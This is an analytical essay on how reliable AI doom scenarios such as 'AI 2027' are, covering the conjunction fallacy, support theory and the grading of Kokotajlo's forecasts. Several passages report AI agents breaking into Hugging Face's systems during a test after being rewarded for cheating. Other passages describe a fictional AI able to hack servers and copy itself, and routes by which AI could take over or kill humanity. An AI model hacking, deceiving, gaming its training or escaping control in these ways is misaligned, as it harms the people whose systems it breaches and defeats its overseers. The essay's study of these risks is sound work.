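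Readers often miss these distinctions. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) describes *AI 2027* as asserting that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade, although Kokotajlo and colleagues introduced the scenario as "one of many possible futures". In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's "consensus prediction" in November 2026 was that an AI able to match an AI company's researchers would arrive sometime in 2027. "Consensus prediction" could mean that 2027 is the most likely year, the median, or the year by which the project is nearly sure such an AI will have arrived.

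### The exact story and its trajectory

Kokotajlo and colleagues compared their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. The comparison is good because a general might reasonably give such a war a 5% chance and still be sure that any advance account of its battles would be wrong.

The same gap exists between a scenario and its trajectory, the wider class of futures it represents. Suppose the trajectory has a 25% chance. To turn it into a story, a writer must settle ten independent details, such as the name of the leading company's rival or the month of a committee's vote, each with five equally likely answers. The exact story then has a chance of 0.25 ÷ 5¹⁰, or about one in 39 million. The trajectory still has a 25% chance because it includes every combination of those details.

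Disproving one of those details therefore does not weaken the case for the trajectory. In *AI 2027*, the US defence department signs a certain kind of contract with OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project wrote that it was "not at all confident" that this was the most likely arrangement, and had picked one "for the sake of concreteness". If an expert on military procurement showed that the department would never use such a contract, the rest of the story would stay the same.

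Harms treated the theft of the weights similarly. He doubted that China would risk its spies to steal them by February 2027, but thought it plausible that the Chinese government would have started to take over its AI companies by then. American intelligence could notice this, and the US government might react much as it does in the scenario. He concluded that the theft did not matter much to the course of events.

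Some details matter to one trajectory but not to another. *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain a clear lead over the other American companies, whereas Harms expected several of them to stay close together. This difference matters little to the trajectory "AI takes over AI research and humans lose control of it", since any of the companies could build the dangerous system. It matters more to the slowdown ending, which needs one committee to be able to slow the leading project without another American company overtaking it. Several close rivals would make that much harder.

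A reader can test whether a scenario's outcome depends on a detail by replacing the detail with the most plausible alternative and asking whether the outcome would still follow. If it would not, as with the assumption that AI can speed up AI research, refuting the detail is an argument against the whole class of similar scenarios.

Defenders of a scenario can abuse the distinction by widening the class each time a prediction fails, so they should say in advance which events would rule out the whole class. Failed details are also somewhat informative even when none of them affects the outcome, because a writer who gets most of them wrong may have misjudged the larger steps too.

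People can also estimate the probability of a broad class of outcomes without describing a scenario. Wennerberg quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gave "maybe 20%" to the possibility that problems with AI's goals would stop people living normally within a year, including through death, enslavement, major wars or the release of bioweapons. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave more than 10% to AI killing all humans within a decade. Hubinger's outcome is much narrower, but he allowed ten times as long. Neither estimate depends on the details of *AI 2027*, but both are personal judgements.

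### Weak links at the end of the chain

Even a broad class of scenarios has necessary steps. For an AI to choose to kill everyone and do it, somebody must build a system capable of this, the system must have goals that lead it to try, and the attempt must succeed. Suppose a forecaster has good grounds for giving the first step a 60% chance, and the second a 50% chance if the first happens, but can't say whether the third would then have a 5% or a 90% chance. The probability of all three could be anywhere from 1.5% to 27%, and better evidence about the first two steps would not narrow that range much.

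The early steps have the most evidence behind them because researchers can measure how AI systems improve. Scott Alexander relied on this trend in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker, a psychologist, had objected that any intelligent system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander answered that each generation of AI has been more intelligent than the last, and that at some point AI will exceed human intelligence. This is a good reply to doubts that AI will surpass us, but it doesn't show how quickly a superintelligence could build factories or test a weapon, and Pinker's point about experiments applies there too.

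Evidence about the middle of the chain is newer and more disputed. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's judgement that present systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at skills including long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. But Axios points to recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own. The best known is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects that OpenAI had switched off its standard safeguards for the test, and that training had rewarded the agents for cheating. On that account, the incident is good evidence that training can produce deception, but weak evidence that a released product would try to seize power.

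The final step of an extinction scenario has the least support. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, complained that such scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then cover humanity's destruction in "two or three vague paragraphs". He granted that machines could become better than the best humans, but doubted that they could move enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation by 2030, or prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing. An observer can be sure that a much stronger chess player will win, even without knowing how. Kaveh argued that this confidence does not carry over to the physical world, where transport takes time and events are hard to predict.

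Wennerberg's main example, *AI 2027*, largely fits the description. The passage he quotes covers the release of the weapon, the deaths of most people and the hunt for survivors in two sentences, but these events involve several difficult steps. The weapon must reach almost everyone before anyone detects it and then work nearly everywhere at once, and drones must find the people in bunkers and submarines.

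One reply is that these sentences illustrate a class of methods, and that a superintelligence could use another method if the one described would fail. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several kinds of event in which AI leads to the deaths of all or almost all humans, and presents them as avoidable. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) makes MIRI's case without a dated story. It argues that AI can go far beyond human ability, that it will very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

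Different routes to human extinction by AI share some of their difficulties, so adding routes to a list raises the total probability by less than their number suggests. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, wrote in Scientific American that every route he examined would be "immensely challenging". In each, the AI would need extinction as an objective, control of the relevant physical systems and the ability to persuade people.

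A stronger reply draws on the earlier part of the race ending. By 2030 the American government has installed the AI throughout its military and administration, and robots are building more robots. People have approved the construction and think it benefits them, so the AI does not have to move its materials in secret. It also helps to run the institutions that would be looking for an attack. This answers much of Kaveh's point about detection, but his point about transport and materials still applies, because the story requires an enormous robot economy within about two years of the decision to race. His argument is therefore stronger against extinction by 2030 than against a similar outcome with no fixed date. The reply also makes the earlier steps more important, since it works only if governments would hand over that much control.

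Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* argues that general warnings outline no specific pathway to extinction and so leave people with nothing to do about it. A specific pathway would answer that criticism, but each added detail would make the scenario less probable. A list of the conditions that many pathways share would be more useful, because people could look for evidence about each condition, and removing one would block several pathways.

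Breakthrough Journal also objects that extinction is the wrong standard. It notes that RAND ruled out nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are too few warheads, even though such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. Similarly, if the AI at the end of *AI 2027* killed a billion people before somebody stopped it, it would have failed at the step that Kaveh does not find credible, but would still have caused the worst disaster in history.

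## Does a vivid story make an outcome seem more likely?

People sometimes judge a detailed story to be more probable than the outcome it leads to, which breaks the conjunction rule. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) reported this error in a July 1982 test of 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

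The same thing happened with two other predictions for 1983. The forecasters judged one about oil, and 245 Canadian students judged one about a flood. Each person saw only one of the two versions.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet relations suspended | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
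| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman thought that a plausible cause makes an outcome easier to believe. To test this, they asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, but 58% chose it. Another 90 students saw a version in which the man with the heart attack and the man over 55 were two unrelated people, and only 29% made the mistake. The individual facts were just as likely as before, so much of the error seems to have come from the link between age and heart disease, and scenarios contain many links like this.

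Adding a motive can have the same effect. In another experiment, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman. They ranked "killed one of his employees" as less likely than "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police", although the first includes every case of the second. Tversky and Kahneman compared this to a lawyer whose guesses about a motive make a case more coherent and persuasive, but can only make it less probable.

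They also warned that scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. Any of the shocks that Harms listed could delay AI, for example, but a forecast built on just one of them would not be convincing.

### Did the forecasters make a mistake?

No forecaster in Istanbul answered both questions about the superpowers, so the result doesn't show that any of them held contradictory beliefs. The people who read about Poland may have learned of a way relations could break down that the others had not considered. If so, the story improved their estimate, and the lower estimate was the worse one. The two averages still can't both be right under the conjunction rule. Events in 1983 couldn't show which group was closer, because both thought a break in relations very unlikely.

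This defence does not work for the heart-attack question, because the students saw both statements side by side and so had all the information they needed to compare them.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has a different objection, which the economist Jason Collins describes in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Gigerenzer argues that many such errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had already found some support for this. When they asked students what percentage of the men in the survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked for the number out of 100 men instead, 25% did. The error rate fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55.

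A reader of *AI 2027* could try the same method by imagining 100 futures that seem possible today, then estimating in how many AI takes power from people, and in how many of those China first steals the weights of an American model. The second number can't be larger than the first, and estimating both makes this easier to see. The method doesn't make either estimate accurate, because nobody can count futures as a doctor can count patients.

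Tversky and Kahneman also cautioned that they had designed their questions to produce errors. Their percentages therefore don't show how often people make such mistakes in ordinary forecasting.

### Imagining an outcome

Simply imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, worked with 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. Asking students to explain the event as well as imagine it made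 no further difference in either experiment.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found similar effects when people imagined events in their own lives, such as winning a contest or being arrested. They also found that householders who had imagined themselves enjoying cable television were later more than twice as likely to subscribe as those who had only received information about it. Imagining the service may have helped them realise that they wanted it, so this result doesn't show that they had misjudged a probability.

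Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed many experiments of this kind and proposed that people explain or imagine a possibility by temporarily assuming it is true and asking how well it fits the evidence. While they do this, they interpret the evidence in its favour, look for more evidence that supports it, and neglect the alternatives. This makes them more confident in the possibility, and some of the added confidence remains after they stop assuming it is true.

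Kokotajlo writes scenarios year by year, which requires the same assumption, that the events of earlier years happened. This is the correct way to estimate a conditional probability, but by the time he reaches 2027 he has treated those events as true many times. His team also rewrote the story repeatedly, and imagining an event again and again can make it seem even more likely.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges this danger. It warns that writing a concrete story can create "illusory confidence", making writers surer of their views while they are still confused about parts they have glossed over. A footnote adds that they may overestimate the likelihood of a scenario they have written in detail because they can imagine it more easily than the ones they haven't written. The team thought some false confidence was probably unavoidable, but that writing a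 scenario still reduced confusion more than abstract argument did. It recommended outside reviewers and several different scenarios. Outside reviewers can help because they have not spent months imagining the story, though reading it may still make it seem more likely to them.

How easily people can imagine an outcome may matter most when its true probability is small. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments in which mock jurors considered a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence. The jurors gave the claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. Similarly, readers told of a 1% chance of an AI takeover might take it more seriously once they could picture one.

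### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler gave a more general account of these effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge the description of an event, and that a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. The support for a description A, written s(A), is the strength of the evidence that a person can think of for it. The judged probability of A rather than an alternative B is

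P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose someone then unpacks A, which means replacing it with a list of the separate ways in which it could happen, A₁ and A₂. According to the theory,

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂),

so the list seems at least as likely as the single description, and often more likely, even though they cover exactly the same events. In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about the death of a randomly chosen American. On average, students gave natural causes a 58% chance. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%.

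As an invented example, suppose the support for "an AI catastrophe by 2040" is 1 and the support for "no AI catastrophe by 2040" is 9. The judged probability of catastrophe is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. A writer then divides catastrophe into an AI takeover, an engineered pandemic and an accidental war, each with a support of 0.6. The total support for catastrophe is now 1.8, so its judged probability rises to 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 9), or about 17%.

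Unpacking the ways to avoid a catastrophe makes one seem less likely. If the writer describes a stall in progress, a successful treaty and good safety research, for example, the support for avoiding a catastrophe might rise from 9 to 15. With the support for catastrophe back at 1, its judged probability would be 1 ÷ 16, or about 6%. A reader should therefore be wary of an estimate made after seeing the routes to only one outcome.

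Support theory also explains how a sensible person can give three rival outcomes probabilities that total more than 100%. Suppose each outcome has a support of 1. When the person judges the first, they think of the other two only as "something else", which gets a support of 1.5 instead of 2. The first outcome then gets a probability of 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%. If the person judges the other two the same way, the total is 120%.

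### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found this pattern among experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes exercises in which specialists and non-specialists considered possible futures for Canada, where Quebec might secede, and for Japan. They thought through specific ways each broad outcome could come about and judged how likely these were. The outcomes were mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should have totalled 100%. After the exercises, the totals rose well above that, because each story made its outcome seem more likely and people did not lower their estimates for the others enough to compensate.

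The exercises had the largest effect on the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and tolerate uncertainty. They had less effect on hedgehogs, who explain most things through one big idea and could more easily dismiss a story that did not fit it. The result was surprising because foxes were generally the better forecasters. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that when events surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. Taking new possibilities seriously probably helps people learn from real events, but it may also lead them to give imagined events too much weight.

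Tetlock also tried the method on a past event, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended without a war between the superpowers. Experts who considered the separate ways the crisis could have turned violent judged violence to have been more likely than experts who considered it as a single possibility. This may have corrected an error, since people who know how a crisis ended tend to think it had to end that way. But the exercise could also lead experts to overestimate the chance of violence, and we cannot tell whether it did because the true probability is unknown.

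Experts can check whether their probabilities add up to 100% even when they can't check their accuracy. If someone gives three mutually exclusive futures 60%, 50% and 40%, the total is 150%, so at least one figure is too high. Dividing each by 1.5 gives 40%, 33% and 27%. These figures add up to 100%, but they are still wrong if one story was much more persuasive than the evidence justified.

Forecasters can learn to check their scenarios. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a forecasting project that trained some participants to develop scenarios and others to reason about probability. The training took less than an hour a year. Participants in the scenario group were told to make the probabilities of their options total 100%, question their assumptions, and consider the best and worst cases. There is little evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions, but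 Collins calls this project's training a rare exception.

### When stories reduce overconfidence

Many people are overconfident before they read any scenario. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite experiments in which people were wrong about 20% of the time when they said they were certain of an answer. In their own experiments, people judged their chances of being right more accurately after writing down reasons their answer might be wrong. Writing down reasons in its favour did not help, presumably because people had already thought of them.

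A scenario can give readers a reason to raise their estimate of an outcome when it describes a future they had ignored. Paul Schoemaker, a management researcher, found in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) that people who worked with several contrasting scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. He argued that scenario planning uses one bias to counter another. A coherent story makes an outcome seem more likely than it should, but this may help correct the estimate of a person who had wrongly dismissed that outcome.

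Schoemaker's result is compatible with Tetlock's, and the same process could produce both. Suppose an executive is 90% sure that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2033. Reading one story in which progress stalls and another in which it suddenly accelerates might persuade her to widen the range to 2027–2050. If she instead gave each story its own probability, she might overestimate both, and her probabilities for all the possible outcomes could add up to more than 100%.

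Widening a forecaster's ranges improves her forecasts only if the old ranges were too narrow, for example if only 60% of past outcomes fell within her 90% ranges. If 90% did, wider ranges would make her forecasts less informative and no better calibrated.

A story can also improve a reader's estimate, but only if it adds a possibility that the reader had overlooked. Suppose a reader gives a disaster a 2% chance after considering two ways it could happen, then reads about a third with an independent 1% chance. The estimate should rise to about 3%. If the 2% was meant to cover every way the disaster could happen, including unfamiliar ones, it is less clear how much the estimate should change. If the reader had already considered the third way, a more vivid description of it should not change the estimate.

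Writers can also discover omissions in their own plans. The AI Futures Project wanted its prescriptive scenario to have the United States and China agree to pause before either had AI that could outdo human programmers. The team then realised that a robust agreement would need ways to verify compliance, many of which did not yet exist, so it added an earlier crash programme to develop them. This improved the plan and made the story more convincing, but the agreement now depended on another large project succeeding. The AI Futures Project treats a plausible story of success as a minimum requirement for a policy, but not as enough to show that the policy is good.

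### Recent experiments on stories and AI

Psychologists' findings about elections, floods and heart attacks may apply to *AI 2027*, but this is an inference, because recent experiments have tested either stories about other risks or other kinds of writing and speech about AI.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared reading a story with helping to write one. The researchers built an AI system that helps people write about how an event would affect their own lives, and tested it in two experiments with 1,007 and 894 American adults. About a third of the participants in the first experiment used it to write about waiting 14 months for a medical appointment after cuts to science funding, and about a third in the second used it to write about a cyberattack on satellites. The rest either read an expert's story on the same topic or used the system to write about something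 unrelated.

People who wrote about the risk felt it was closer to their own lives than people who read an expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average writer scored higher than about 64% of the readers. Both differences were at least twice as large when the writers were compared with people who wrote about something unrelated.

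Feeling close to a risk did not always change what people wanted the government to do. Writing about satellites increased support for protecting them by 0.54 standard deviations compared with reading. For science funding, the difference was only 0.16, and writing about it showed no clear difference from writing about something unrelated. People who knew little about science funding changed more than those who knew a lot. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not ask participants how likely the events were, so the results are better evidence about concern than about judgements of probability. The results do suggest that people who help to write a scenario may be more affected than people who read it.

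Field (2025) ran a closer test in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with a background in machine learning. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four texts. One was a vivid excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes rapid progress towards superintelligence. Another was an ordinary news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

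Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small for Field to rule out chance, and the vivid excerpt had no clearly different effect from the other texts. One participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also measured agreement with statements, and someone can raise their probability of catastrophe from 5% to 10% without changing any answers.

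An early date alone doesn't seem to alarm the public. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports a March 2024 survey in which respondents read short accounts of experts predicting that AI would threaten many jobs. The accounts gave the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060. People who read the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read the latest.

The largest change in views about AI followed a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked 89 attendees how likely AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment if nobody impeded its development. Soares co-wrote the book. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% gave a higher probability afterwards and nobody gave a lower one. Among self-described experts,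 20% gave a lower probability and nobody gave a higher one. The newcomers may have responded to good arguments, vivid examples or the mood of the room, and the survey had no comparison group that could separate these. People who choose to attend such an event may also be unusually open to its message.

A frightening story may make some good outcomes seem more likely. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an informal experiment in which 42 people from an online group estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half of them first imagined being the American president and learning of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. The paper tentatively concludes that imagining this crisis made cooperation seem more likely. With so few people, the result could easily be due to chance, but a reader of a scenario about an AI race might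 reasonably conclude that both governments would see the danger and try to stop.

An experiment could give some people the race ending of *AI 2027*, some the slowdown ending, and others the same arguments and evidence without a story. Everyone would then estimate the probabilities of several mutually exclusive outcomes. If each ending raised the estimate for its own outcome more than the plain arguments did, the story would account for some of the increase. Researchers could repeat the questions a month later to see how much of the increase had lasted.

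## How accurate have AI scenarios been so far?

Two of Daniel Kokotajlo's scenarios are now old enough to check. He published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and *AI 2027* has been online for eighteen months. Both have been fairly accurate about the direction of the technology but less accurate about how governments and the public would react. Progress has also been slower than *AI 2027* depicts.

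### *What 2026 looks like*

The most systematic grading is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by a member of the online forum LessWrong. It lists 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judges each one.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The grader spent about an hour on the scores, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was by then working with Kokotajlo. The list also mixes bold predictions with safe ones, so "The hype is building" counts as much as a precise technical claim. The grader therefore rated difficulty separately, and found that every outright miss went beyond the expert consensus at the time. Technical predictions generally did better than those about society.

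In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo goes through the full period with the editor Clara Collier, who calls his 2021 predictions "frighteningly accurate". The most impressive ones concern how people would build AI. Kokotajlo expected companies to stop competing mainly on model size and instead let models run for longer before answering, write notes to themselves, and work together in what he called bureaucracies. These are close to the reasoning models and teams of agents that companies now sell. He also foresaw training runs costing over $100 million and American limits on chip sales to China, though he dated the limits to 2024 and they came in 2022.

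His largest error was about politics. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet until, by 2026, liberals and conservatives used separate technology. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this". He also thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, but it got worse. He sometimes predicted the right result for the wrong reason. For example, he predicted capable AI agents for 2025, but thought they would come from training language models to play games such as Diplomacy. Companies trained them on mathematics, programming and web research instead.

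Some of the predictions are too vague to score. Kokotajlo believes he overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories, but concedes that he didn't give enough numbers for anyone to tell how wrong he was. His prediction about AI propaganda may also be impossible to score clearly. He thinks the propaganda could be as influential as he predicted without anyone noticing, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results.

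Only the forecaster, a colleague and two admirers have graded the predictions so far. A hostile grader would probably reach different totals, but several of the best predictions, such as the one about chip restrictions, are easy to verify from public records.

### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in February 2026. For each measurable prediction, they estimated a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the story. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and $500 billion six months later. In the story, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, after two months. On this rough count, the multiplier for valuation is about a third.

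Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was one of the slow areas. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Computing power grew mostly as predicted, although Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025.

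The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. If four predictions about computing power each have a multiplier of 1 and one about research speed has 0.4, the average of all five is 0.88. Averaging within each category first, and then across the two categories, gives 0.7. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, which gave 58–66% depending on the method. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

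In July 2026 they added a note that newer data suggested a pace of about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then gave a range of 70–90%. The team also changed the list of predictions. It removed the mid-2025 test scores and the late-2025 computing figures, and began to estimate separately how much public and internal models speed up research. Because of these changes, the rise from 65% does not measure how much AI progress sped up in those months.

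The largest remaining miss was a survey measure of how much attention the public pays to AI, which had not risen. In the discussion below the update, a team member suggested that they should perhaps have left this measure out, since public awareness doesn't make AI improve faster or slower. That is reasonable for estimating when AGI will arrive. But *AI 2027* also forecasts how people will respond to AI, so the miss should stay in the record.

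A pace multiplier also gives a simple way to revise the story's dates. In *AI 2027*, the last stage, from automated coding to superintelligence, takes up 2027, or roughly months 21 to 33 after publication. Dividing those months by the multiplier of 0.65 gives months 32 to 51, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this stage would come slightly later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

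Progress at 65–75% of the story's pace is slower than the story predicted, but it is roughly what the team expected. Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one that moves faster than about 80% of the futures he considered plausible. The team kept the early date partly because, as Lifland told AXRP, moving the key events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting.

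### The story's 2026 and the real one

In the scenario's chapter on early 2026, OpenBrain's AI systems make its algorithmic research 50% faster. The *Q2.5* update calls this chapter "very on-point". Observer (2026), a New York news site, also credits the scenario with foreseeing the success of coding agents, and quotes Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, as saying that AI writes "pretty much 100%" of the company's code.

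The share of code that AI writes does not show how much faster the work goes, and estimates of the speed-up differ widely. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated in an April survey that AI made them 4 times as fast, and Kokotajlo's best guess for coding at the leading companies was 2 times as fast.

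Even an exact figure for coding would not be enough to test the prediction, because the scenario's 50% speed-up applies to all algorithmic research, including the time experiments take to run. Suppose coding takes up half of a research project. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the project takes 75% as long, so research goes 33% faster. Making coding 1.2 times as fast would speed up research by only 9%, and making it four times as fast would speed up research by 60%. The predicted 50% is within this range, so it is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it.

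Progress in coding has also led at least one forecaster outside the team to change their forecast. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised their estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

The chapter on mid-2026 has done worse. In that chapter, the Chinese government starts to nationalise AI research and gathers its best chips at a nuclear power plant. The AI Futures Project wrote in August that it would probably have heard by then if this had happened, and called the chapter "more of a miss". Two of the chapter's background details seem about right. The leading Chinese company is six months behind the best American models in the story, and about four months behind on one index of AI ability. The estimate that China has 12% of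 the world's AI computing power still seemed reasonable to the team.

The story was too optimistic about security. In it, OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal hackers and disloyal employees by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that level of security, because neither is yet secure against current AI agents. The story also includes nothing in 2026 like the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The nearest event comes in January 2027, when OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 could hack into servers and copy itself if it escaped, but can't tell whether it would.

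Observer argues that the scenario placed job disruption too late, citing an unemployment rate of 5.7% among recent American graduates at the end of 2025, compared with 4.4% among workers overall. This gap alone doesn't show that AI was responsible, since employers can cut back on junior staff for many reasons. The scenario's predictions for late 2026 include turmoil for junior programmers and a protest of 10,000 people in Washington, and there are still a few months left for them to come true.

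Slowdowns at AI companies would make scenarios harder to grade later. In August the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume progress as fast as technically feasible. If companies pause training and AGI arrives late as a result, the delay would not count against those forecasts. The pause would still depart from *AI 2027*, in which the scenario's AI company does not seriously consider slowing down until 2027.

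### titotal's critique of the timeline models

The forecast of automated coding that accompanied the story came from computer models. In June 2025, a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of those models. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in full that December in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), accepting several corrections but rejecting most of the criticisms.

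The critique mainly addressed the time-horizon method. METR times skilled people on programming tasks and finds the length of task at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. In early 2025 that length was about 15 minutes. The method extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. It also allows for AI speeding up the research along the way.

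The answer depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The model gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling of the horizon takes the same time. It gave another 45% to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes t months, then n doublings on the faster curve take

t × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months.

As n grows, this total approaches 10t. With t = 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the start of 2029, even without allowing for faster research. titotal objected that this date does not depend on how capable AI is at the start. The table shows how long it takes to reach a horizon of about 1,000 hours from two starting points.

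| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Exponential curve | Faster curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 12 | 54 months | 32 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 48 | 216 months | 45 months |

On the faster curve, a starting horizon 60 billion times shorter would delay the AI's arrival by only about a year. How quickly the doubling time shrinks matters much more. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months instead of 45. Yet the original model treated the 10% as certain.

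Lifland answered that the speed of each doubling should depend on how capable the AI already is. If today's horizon were much shorter, today's doubling time should be much longer, which would shift the whole curve later. This answers the nanosecond example but does not show that the faster curve is right. He gave two other arguments for that curve. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, so if such an AI ever exists, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. Second, he thought that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that learns to manage a one-year project has already learned most of what it needs for a two-year one.

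The first argument is sound if an AI can reach that level, but we can't tell from it or from the data when the faster growth begins. titotal drew six curves that each plausibly fit the measurements. Superhuman coders arrive in less than a year on one of them and never on another. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

titotal also found a plain error in the code. The model assumed that AI was making research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. Halfway between these points, it used a speed-up of 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the added speed, 0.1 and 7.5, which gives a total speed-up of only 1.87. Correcting this alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. With all the corrections that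 titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted, and a few of the team's own, the median with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

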